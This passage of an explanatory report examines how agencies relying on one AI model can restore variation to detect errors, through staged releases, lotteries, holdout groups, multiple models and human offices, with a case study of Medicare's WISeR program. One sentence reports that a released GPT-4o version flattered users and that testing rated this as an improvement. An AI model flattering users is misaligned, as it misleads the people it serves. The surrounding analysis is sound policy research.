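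The sample also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. The pupils, chatbot users and programmers in these cases could all see that something was wrong and complain in public. A model that wrongly refused 1 benefit claim in 500 might keep doing so for years if the claimants believed the refusal letters and did not appeal.

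## Restoring variation while keeping one model

A benefits agency that runs on one model controls the instructions every copy receives, so it can deliberately treat some cases differently and follow what happens to them. This lets it find mistakes without waiting for wronged claimants to complain. In principle, planned differences could replace the accidental ones, harm fewer people and leave better records. But natural variation was useful in several ways, and each method of introducing planned variation restores only some of them.

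| Method | What it restores |
|---|---|
| Releasing a change to a few offices first | A warning while most claimants are still unaffected |
| Keeping a random share of cases under the old rule | A comparison group that lasts after the rollout |
| Drawing lots for close cases | Comparisons like those between strict and lenient officials |
| Giving every refused case a small chance of approval | Outcomes for people the model would always refuse |

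### Releasing a change to a few offices first

A staged release is a deliberate version of the accidental pilot. The agency sends new instructions or new weights to the copies in 10 of its 1,000 offices, waits, and then either continues the release or goes back to the old version.

Planned variation has two advantages over accidental variation. An agency can pick its first offices by lottery, so that they differ from the rest only by chance, whereas Indiana started with relatively rural counties. The agency can also set the wait between groups in advance. If wrong refusals take 60 days to surface, the second group should start at least 60 days after the first.

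In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start at different times, in random order. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists this design among the ways to test an algorithm that advises people, along with trials that randomise single decisions. Randomising single decisions allows a sharper comparison, because the same office handles cases with and without the change being tested. Releasing a change office by office, as a stepped wedge does, makes problems easier for outsiders to notice. For example, a food bank may notice 50 wrong refusals if they all come from the office next door, but nobody would notice them if they were scattered across the country.

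Randomising single decisions can also mislead when an official has the final say. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that is missing half the time. In one of the paper's models, a judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 per cent, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will find no effect, even though full adoption would change every decision on which the judge and the score disagree.

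Raji and Liu based these models on psychology and explored them in simulations, so the models show how a trial could go wrong but not how often this happens. One remedy is for the agency to randomise twice, first assigning officials by lottery to see the advice in 20, 50 or 100 per cent of their cases, then choosing those cases at random. An agency whose copies decide alone mostly avoids the problem, because a copy working on one claim has no habits from the previous claim.

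### Keeping some cases under the old rule

Once every office in a staged release has switched to the new rule, there is no group left to compare against. If hardship rises a year later, the agency can't tell whether the new rule or a weak economy caused it. It could if it had kept a random 1 per cent of cases under the old rule.

If the new rule prevents one wrong denial in every 500 cases, withholding it from 1,000 of the 100,000 cases handled each day causes two wrong denials a day, or 730 a year.

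A retained share of cases is slow to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose the new rule raises wrong denials from 5 to 5.2 per cent of cases, or one extra wrong denial in every 500 cases. After 60 days, the agency could measure the difference to within about 0.17 percentage points, barely enough to detect it. If the mistakes take another 60 days to surface, the agency will have wrongly denied nearly 24,000 extra people by the time it finds out. Retained cases are more useful for measuring large or lasting effects than for limiting harm, which a staged release does better.

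The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already combines targeted audits with random ones. It uses a risk score to find returns that probably understate the tax owed, and it also audits about 15,000 returns a year picked at random from groups of similar taxpayers (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay overall and to train the risk score. It leaves the targeted audits out of the training so that the score is not trained only on cases it selected.

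Henderson and colleagues used records from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one system for choosing audits could both raise revenue and estimate underpayment among all taxpayers. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias. Their own method removes it by giving every return a known chance of selection, though the estimates then vary more from year to year.

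The IRS sample has been shrinking, and critics complain that random audits burden honest taxpayers. Planned variation is vulnerable in general because a comparison group needs funding and can disappear in a budget cut, whereas the differences between officials needed no funding.

If the agency only wants to know how often its refusals were legally correct, staff can review a random sample. About 1,070 reviews are enough to estimate the error rate to within 3 percentage points. Catching the errors this way would take many more reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random checking as a baseline for other methods. The baseline checks each decision with a probability of 95 per cent to guarantee an error rate of no more than 5 per cent, whatever the quality of the model.

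### Drawing lots for close cases

Many borderline claims used to depend on which official happened to get the file. An agency could recreate this element of chance openly. If it scores claims from 0 to 100 and normally approves those above 50, it could draw lots for all claims between 45 and 55. Researchers could then compare lottery winners and losers across the whole band, instead of only people right beside a cutoff.

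Some research funders, including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, already choose at random from all proposals above a minimum standard, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). An outstanding proposal can then lose to a clearly weaker one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by funding the best proposals automatically, rejecting the worst and drawing lots for those in the middle. But this creates two sharp cutoffs instead of one. An applicant who scores 54.9 would have an even chance, while one who scores 55.1 would be certain of approval. A smooth lottery raises the chance of approval gradually with the score.

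*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness can require a lottery even if nobody learns anything from it. The argument relies on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason to give someone a good. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51 per cent chance of survival and the other 49 per cent, always choosing the first treats the second's nearly equal claim as worth nothing. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction".

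The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can give a good to someone with hardly any claim to it while a person in desperate need goes without. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among people near the cutoff.

They also argue for partial lotteries because a model's rankings are uncertain. A model trained on slightly different data would rank some people differently, so a fixed ranking makes the same people bear its mistakes every time. This is worse when many decision-makers rely on similar models. In one of their simulations with several decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered each one's expected results by 2 per cent but cut the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20 per cent.

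Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test how much a partial lottery would reduce accuracy. They imagined a programme for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, with places for a quarter of the people in the data. When the highest scorers got every place, about 63 per cent of those selected were in the intended group. Giving half the places to the top scorers and the rest by lottery to people near the cutoff lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

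They lost even less when they limited the lottery to people on whom different versions of a model disagreed. They retrained a model 11 times on different halves of the data, gave places directly to anyone all 11 versions selected, and held a lottery among everyone else selected by at least one version. For one type of model, the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff.

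This argument applies better to places on a training course than to the dispute over "regular support". Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant without comparing them to others. Much the same is true of a benefit owed by law to everyone who meets its conditions. An eligible claimant has a right to the money however strong other people's claims are, so a lottery that could refuse her would be wrong.

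### Why every kind of refusal needs some chance

A lottery among claimants near the cutoff reveals nothing about a claimant whose score drops from 80 to 40 because she mentioned her sister's groceries. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why such gaps in knowledge can be permanent.

Their example is a new bank that expects to make a profit if at least 70 per cent of its loans are repaid. It starts by lending only to people above a certain credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820. It then trains a model on the repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70 per cent. In simulations with 10,000 applicants, banks whose starting score was 650 or higher ended up with almost useless lending rules. Collecting more data did not help, because none of it came from people below the starting score.

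Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a lender will never reach the best possible rule, however many times it retrains, if two conditions hold. First, the starting rule is too strict, refusing everyone the best rule would refuse and some other people as well. Second, retraining never leads the lender to approve a kind of applicant it refused before. The second condition is realistic because many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the recorded cases. If everyone who got a loan repaid it as predicted, the records contain no errors.

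A lender can learn whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. It could approve everyone who looks likely to repay and, say, a random 1 in 50 of the rest. From the results it can work out how any other rule would have performed, including the best one. It can later lower the 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 and come as close as it likes to the best rule's results, as long as the chance never falls to zero. Instead of choosing at random, it could approve every fiftieth applicant it would otherwise refuse, provided that applicants could not arrange to be fiftieth.

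Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and then approves 2 per cent of them at random. It will observe 200 outcomes it would otherwise have missed. If half of the 10,000 would really repay, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points

The lender's estimate will therefore probably fall between 43 and 57 per cent. That is precise enough to show that lending to the whole group would lose money, since the lender needs 70 per cent to repay. Getting this estimate costs the lender about 100 unpaid loans.

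A benefits agency could use the same lottery to measure how its refusals affect people. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims a day, then pays 200 of them at random. If about a fifth of refused claimants miss their rent, comparing one day's 200 winners with the other 9,800 would measure the effect of the money on missed rent to within about 6 percentage points. But if only 1 refusal in 100 involves groceries, the 200 winners will include about two such claimants, and the agency would need about 100 days to collect 200 of them. Giving grocery claims a higher chance of winning would shorten the wait, but the agency would only know to do this if somebody already suspected a problem with groceries.

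Kilbertus and colleagues also tried their method on records of people in Broward County, Florida, who were screened with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They simulated 200 rounds of parole decisions. A fixed rule did slightly better at first, but from about the hundredth round, the rules that kept some chance of release had better cumulative results. The researchers had to treat the records as complete, although earlier decisions had probably shaped them too.

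### Testing the most uncertain candidates

A lottery uses some of its trials on cases that the agency already understands well. The exploring algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* avoids this by favouring applicants whose prospects are most uncertain, and it chose better candidates than human recruiters did.

Li and colleagues tested the exploring algorithm on the company's records of 88,666 past applications, so it didn't affect who got an interview. They trained it and a greedy algorithm on applications from before 2018, then had both choose among later applicants in batches of 100. The algorithms could learn only from people the company had interviewed, so if the exploring algorithm picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five.

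Perhaps for this reason, neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the 16 months of the test. Li and colleagues therefore altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm soon began to select many more Black applicants. The other algorithm rarely selected any at the start, so it took much longer to discover the change. The evidence that exploration speeds up learning therefore comes from an invented and extreme change, unlike the evidence that it finds good candidates, which comes from real applicants.

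This kind of exploration also isn't random, because the algorithm always makes the same choice from the same data. It is good at finding promising cases but poor at measuring everyone else. When Henderson and colleagues selected tax returns in a similar way, their estimates for all taxpayers stayed biased unless they also relied heavily on random selection.

### Why random outputs are not enough

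Language models already pick words partly at random, so when an agency uses copies of one model to decide claims, the decisions amount to a lottery. The results are useless, however, unless the agency knows each claimant's chance of approval and follows up both the approved and the refused.

In a hypothetical example, a benefit has no effect on whether its 2,000 claimants pay their rent on time. Half of them write clear letters and half write vague ones. The model approves 90 per cent of the clear letters and 10 per cent of the vague ones. People who write clear letters are also better organised, and 90 per cent of them pay their rent on time, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

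| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Clear letters | 900, of whom 810 pay on time | 100, of whom 90 pay on time |
| Vague letters | 100, of whom 60 pay on time | 900, of whom 540 pay on time |
| All claimants | 87% pay on time | 63% pay on time |

An agency that stored only its decisions would conclude that the benefit raised on-time payment by 24 percentage points. If it had recorded the chances, it could correct the mistake by counting each person more heavily the less likely their decision was:

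estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of (outcome / chance of the decision received)

- N is the number of claimants, here 2,000.
- The outcome is 1 for someone who paid on time and 0 for someone who did not.

For approved claimants, this gives (810/0.9 + 60/0.1) / 2,000, or 75 per cent. For refused claimants, it gives (90/0.1 + 540/0.9) / 2,000, also 75 per cent, so the false effect disappears. Kilbertus et al. and Henderson et al. both rely on this kind of weighting. It becomes unreliable when chances are very small, because one person with a 1 per cent chance counts as 100 people.

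An agency could have the model score each letter and have a separate program make the random draw, recording the probability and the result. The agency would then not need to rerun every letter many times to estimate the probabilities.

### The price of learning on purpose

A claimant who loses a lottery while her neighbour wins can complain that similar cases were treated differently, as can a claimant who gets a harsh official. Kahneman and colleagues' objection to noise applies to both. The usual reply is that officials always treated similar cases differently, without recording it. Jain and colleagues add that human inconsistency was never a fair lottery, because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

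That is a good reply to anyone who wants the officials back, but a weaker one to someone who prefers a single model that gives everybody the same answer. To persuade that person, the agency has to show that it doesn't yet know which answer is right and that the lottery will help it find out. Once it knows, it should stop or shrink the lottery.

Learning also harms some people. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, ask who gets to decide how much present harm a future benefit is worth, and point out that a loan can badly hurt someone who can't afford it. They accept randomised trials in medicine, where people agree on the goals, results usually carry over from one patient to another, and safeguards protect the participants. They doubt that these conditions hold for most social policies.

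An agency can partly answer this objection by using lotteries only to approve people it would otherwise refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a version of their rule that works this way and never refuses anyone who looks likely to repay. For benefits, taxpayers would then bear most of the cost. The agency would have to promise never to reclaim the money, or lottery winners could end up with debts like those of Robodebt's victims. In lending and bail, an extra approval can still hurt the borrower or a victim of crime.

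The law may rule out some of these methods. If an agency must give reasons for each refusal, losing a random draw may not be a good enough reason. An agency may also have no power to pay people who don't qualify. The legal risk is lower when the law already leaves the agency a choice, such as which offices get an update first. The law can also favour random samples. Henderson and colleagues note that many US agencies must estimate their improper payments, and that 2018 federal guidance called for statistically valid estimates.

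An exploring algorithm that uses race raises a separate problem under discrimination law. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from theirs, the Black and Hispanic share of the people it selected for interview fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which was still higher than the share among those selected by recruiters.

The hardest objection to answer is that planners can test only what they think of. OpenAI ran a trial before releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o, but the ratings it compared made flattery look like an improvement. Even careful random audits miss things. According to the US congressional watchdog GAO, adjusting for what IRS examiners failed to detect raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion. The IRS is now piloting AI to help select returns for these audits. If this leaves some kinds of return with no chance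 of selection, the sample will be less useful for measurement.

If the agency keeps a list of who won each lottery, researchers can link it years later to outcomes that nobody measured at the time, such as evictions or hospital visits, much as they linked bail judges' decisions to guilty pleas and lost jobs. Even with these records, comparing the two groups can't reveal faults they share. If the model misreads handwritten rent receipts under both the old and new instructions, both groups lose the same benefits.

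## Restoring variation by using different models and people

An agency could buy models from several companies, or keep people in charge of some offices, so that each might catch the others' mistakes. A second model might correctly read the handwritten rent receipts that the first one misreads. This approach works only if the models and people make mistakes on different claims, and models from different companies often make mistakes on the same ones.

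### Two weaker rankings against one better one

The best-known mathematical argument for using several decision-makers comes from hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagined two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that the firms can hire worse people on average when both use the algorithm.

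For example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, of whom one is strong and two are weak. Each firm's recruiters independently rank the strong candidate first 75 per cent of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 90 per cent of the time and last otherwise. If both firms rely on recruiters, they miss the strong candidate only when both rankings are wrong, which happens 6.25 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). If both use the algorithm, they miss the strong candidate 10 per cent of the time, because the second firm hires the next candidate on the same faulty list.

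| Who ranks the candidates | Chance that one of the firms hires the strong candidate | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both firms | 93.75% | 46.9% |
| Algorithm at one, recruiters at the other | 97.5% | 56.3% with the algorithm, 41.3% with recruiters |
| Algorithm at both firms | 90% | 45% |

Each firm still has a reason to choose the algorithm. Switching raises its chance from 46.9 to 56.3 per cent if its rival uses recruiters, and from 41.3 to 45 per cent if its rival uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and each ends up with a 45 per cent chance instead of the 46.9 per cent it would have had if neither had switched.

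The loss is usually small. It is 4 per cent in this example, about the same in one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, and about 0.2 per cent in another of their cases, with three firms and four candidates. If the algorithm in the example were right 94 per cent of the time, sharing it would beat using recruiters at both firms. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing does no harm. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose freely among sources of advice, they get at least half the best possible total, provided each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

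The mixture has the best result in the table. A benefits agency chooses for all its offices, so it could adopt a mixture without giving any office a reason to abandon it. But the mixture helps the firms because the second firm independently assesses people the first passed over. Claimants would get a second assessment only if the agency sent refused claims to another decision-maker.

If each of two decision-makers wrongly refuses a share p of eligible claims, the chance that both wrongly refuse the same one is:

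p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With p at 10 per cent, a second look cuts wrongful refusals to 1 per cent if ρ is 0 and makes no difference if ρ is 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26 and hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. In the benefits example, that reduction would lower wrongful refusals from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent.

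### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models differ by comparing the errors of more than 350 of them. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

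Buying from another company would have changed this very little. After allowing for accuracy, two Helm models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's best models are even more alike when they are wrong.

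Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Twenty firms with the same job description each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if every firm had chosen its interviewees at random. As in the pymetrics data, some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the work.

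The 60 per cent figure does not apply directly to benefit claims. A claim has only two possible decisions, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The agency needs to know how often the second model is right about the claims the first gets wrong.

### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Two unrelated decision-makers can get the same cases wrong because those cases are hard. Suppose 80 per cent of claims are easy and 20 per cent are hard, and two unrelated models each get 5 per cent of the easy ones and half of the hard ones wrong. Each model is wrong about 14 per cent of all claims, and both are wrong about the same claim 5.2 per cent of the time. If their errors didn't cluster on the hard claims, that figure would be about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14).

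Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with difficulty taken into account. They used a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

- θ is the model's ability.
- d is how easy the question is.
- a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.
- Φ is a function that rises from 0 to 1.

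Any agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. Once the researchers let d vary between questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they found almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared once they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

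Jo and colleagues concluded that the Helm data can't settle the matter. They found some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models grouped by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at. One of them also worked on the 2025 study, so this is more a disagreement about how to read the evidence than a dispute between rival groups.

Some apparent shared errors are really faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of the models tested had apparently got wrong. A flawed test was sometimes the reason the models agreed so strongly on one "wrong" answer. An agency that scored models against its officials' past decisions could likewise count several models as wrong when the officials had made the error.

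Two models may wrongly refuse the same claim because they had similar training or because the claim was hard. The cause makes no difference to the claimant, but the agency's remedy depends on it. If the models share a blind spot, a reviewer with different training may see what they missed. If the claim is hard because the letter leaves out how often the sister brings food, a third model reading the same letter won't help much, and someone should phone the claimant.

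### Forecasters and programmers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and compared their probabilities with what happened. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging forecasts helps much less when their errors are so highly correlated. If three forecasters have equally large errors that average zero, combining their forecasts cuts the squared error by 53 per cent when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15 per cent when it is 0.77.

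But this comparison is rough. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who separately gave a 20 per cent chance to something that then happened would have identical errors. Surprising events therefore raise the correlation for everyone. The human range also comes from an earlier study. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models, but it combined many people's judgments and could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and its background.

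In the late 1970s, computer scientists facing the same problem proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs every version and uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that separate teams make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran each program on a million tests.

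Six of the programs never failed, and all of them passed more than 99 per cent of the tests. But on some tests, as many as eight failed together. Even if every program had failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000 if the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and when they asked the programmers what had troubled them most, the answers were surprisingly similar.

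Proponents of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest in the method has revived because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

All 27 programs came from one specification, just as every model in a benefits agency would work from one law that leaves "regular support" undefined. Different models can't supply the missing definition, but they might at least reveal the gap if they interpret the phrase differently.

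Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs gave different results. An agency could likewise send an official every claim on which two models disagree. This catches one model's mistakes but misses those that both make. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when one model graded another's answers. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

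### Combining several models into one

Hedden and Raghavan proposed keeping a monoculture but building its single algorithm by combining several. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates differed in true quality, which each firm could estimate only with random error. They compared firms that shared one estimate, firms that each used their own, and firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates. Firms using the average hired the best candidates, firms using their own estimates did almost as well, and firms sharing one estimate did worst.

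Averaging does better because every decision uses all the available information, whereas a firm that relies on its own estimate uses only a fifth of what the five firms know. The average of five independent estimates has a typical error less than half that of a single estimate, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of estimates (1/√5 is about 0.45).

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such a system is always feasible. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test while another's uses social media posts, and collecting both for every candidate may not be worthwhile. Combining the judgment of human managers would mean asking each of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automation. They also expect real algorithms to make correlated errors because they learn from overlapping data, which makes combining them less useful.

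Combining models can make decisions more accurate and still leave researchers with no similar people who were treated differently to compare. Suppose the benefits agency uses three models that each decide 90 per cent of claims correctly and make independent errors. A majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time, but claimants with identical files all get the same decision. If the vote rejects everyone who mentions groceries, the agency never sees what happens when such a claimant gets the money, even if one of the three models would have approved them all.

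The agency could recover that comparison by sending some claims to a single model, chosen at random for each claim. If one model approves 60 per cent of claims and another 70 per cent, the claimants assigned to each form comparison groups like those of strict and lenient judges. But each model is wrong about 10 per cent of claims and the vote about 2.8 per cent, so sending 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 daily claims to single models would cause about 360 more wrong decisions a day.

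Using several models helps less when their errors are correlated, whether the models vote on each claim or the agency picks one model at random. If all three models wrongly refuse the same claims, both methods produce the same wrong refusals.

The agency should keep a record of how each model voted, because the final decisions don't show when the models disagreed. If the vote on grocery claims is nearly always two to one, someone should review how the agency interprets the rule. With only one model, there would be no split votes to prompt that review.

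### What extra models cannot repair

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with only one set of data can train several models that rarely all fail the same person. Training each model on separate data would solve the problem. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging someone, five models trained on five separate datasets would all misjudge the same person in about one in 100,000 cases. But separate data may be expensive or may not exist.

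They proved that the answer depends on where the errors come from. Some parts of a model's training are random, such as its starting weights, so training it again on the same data can produce a different model. When this randomness causes the error, most of the retrained models would judge the person correctly, but when the data cause it, all of them get the person wrong.

For the first kind of error, they showed that repeat training works if the method is replicable, meaning that with the chance element held fixed, it nearly always makes the same prediction about a person even when trained on a different sample. With probability of at least 1 − √ρ, the data are good enough that:

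chance that all k models fail a person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

- q is the chance that a single model fails that person, which must be below a half.
- ρ is the chance that the prediction changes when the data do. It is not the correlation in the earlier formula.
- k is the number of models.

If q is 10 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the formula guarantees, for at least 90 per cent of datasets, that five models will all fail the person at most 0.24 per cent of the time. This requirement produces useful variety because, when predictions barely depend on which data the developer collected, the remaining differences come from the chance element, and fresh runs can correct each other. However, replicable methods need a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that dividing a larger dataset among the models usually needs less.

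For the second kind of error, no number of models is enough. Suppose 1 claimant in 1,000 lives on a houseboat, and the developer trains its models on 1,000 past claims. The chance that the data contain no houseboats is 37 per cent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Ten models trained on data without houseboats could all wrongly refuse people who live on them. The chance of having no houseboats in the data falls to 5 per cent with 3,000 claims and 0.7 per cent with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data any method needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the joint failure rate the developer will accept.

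Their proofs cover yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer. The researchers leave for later work models that share pretrained parts, which is how agencies usually adapt language models. Even so, the result gives agencies a reason to ask suppliers what data their models were trained on. Three models from different companies that learned from much the same public text may offer less protection than two models trained on records from different regions.

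### Keeping people in some offices

Officials can find out things that aren't in the file. They can phone the claimant's sister, or notice that several people from one closed factory have written similar letters. An agency that left decisions to people in 20 of its 1,000 offices, chosen by lottery, would have a comparison group for the model. It would also still have staff who could do the work if the model had to be switched off.

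These offices would need to decide without seeing the model's advice, since officials who usually follow it come to decide as the model does. Spiro looked for this influence among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their forecasts on 179 questions moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than their movement towards the truth could explain. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. These forecasters were also more skilled than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas a caseworker with a long queue has more reason to do so.

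Officials also wouldn't be fully independent of a model that learned from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd tended to be wrong about the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on only five topics, but it is consistent with models learning people's biases along with their knowledge. If the officials and the model are both biased against a certain kind of claimant, comparing their decisions won't reveal the bias.

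Some of the harm would fall on claimants at the human offices. If officials get 8 per cent of decisions wrong and the model gets 5 per cent wrong, the 20 offices, which together decide 2,000 claims a day, will make 60 more mistakes daily than the model would. Such a gap is plausible where the task is prediction, as with bail, but where the task is interpreting a vague rule, officials could make fewer mistakes than the model.

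The comparison would also be less precise than you might expect from 2,000 daily claims, because claimants at one office share a local economy. If the share of claimants who miss their rent typically varies by 3 percentage points between offices, the average of 20 offices has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, however many claims each office handles. Eighty offices would halve that margin but cause 240 extra mistakes a day. Human offices are therefore better for spotting large or unfamiliar problems than for measuring small ones.

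### Medicare's six companies

In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans, launched a program that gives several companies the same kind of decision to make in different places. The program, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the six technology companies that review requests for treatment. Animashaun (2025), in *CMS to Test Prior Authorization Model for Traditional Medicare*, says that each company oversees a set region.

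According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025), the programme covers 17 kinds of service that officials consider overused or prone to fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies may use AI to judge whether a treatment is necessary, but a human clinician must review every refusal. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) explains that a company's pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and that it loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

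Early results suggest the programme is effective by one measure, the use of targeted services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, so a general fall in medical care is a less likely explanation.

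Other evidence is much less favourable. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients. Between January and March, Medicare's managers wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of refusals. The managers had this warning within weeks, while 44 states were still outside the programme, but the public didn't see the letters until October.

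None of this shows whether six companies supply more independent judgment than one. The *JAMA* study compares states with the programme to states without it, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval for anything. The fall in treatments could therefore come from any kind of review, including clerks using a paper checklist, or from doctors who stopped asking because of the paperwork.

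The six states also had unusually high rates of these treatments, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. The study's data include patients who aren't on Medicare. If only half the treatments had been for Medicare patients, and nobody else's care had changed, a 20 per cent fall overall would mean a 40 per cent fall among Medicare patients. A count of treatments also doesn't show whether the patients who didn't get them were better or worse off.

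Comparing the companies with each other is no easier. If one refuses twice as many requests as another, its software may be stricter, or doctors in its region may request more unnecessary treatment. Having six companies also doesn't fix a fault in the contract, because all six earn more when Medicare pays for less. Four of them drew official complaints within three months, which points more to a common cause, such as the payment rule or a hurried launch, than to four separate failures.

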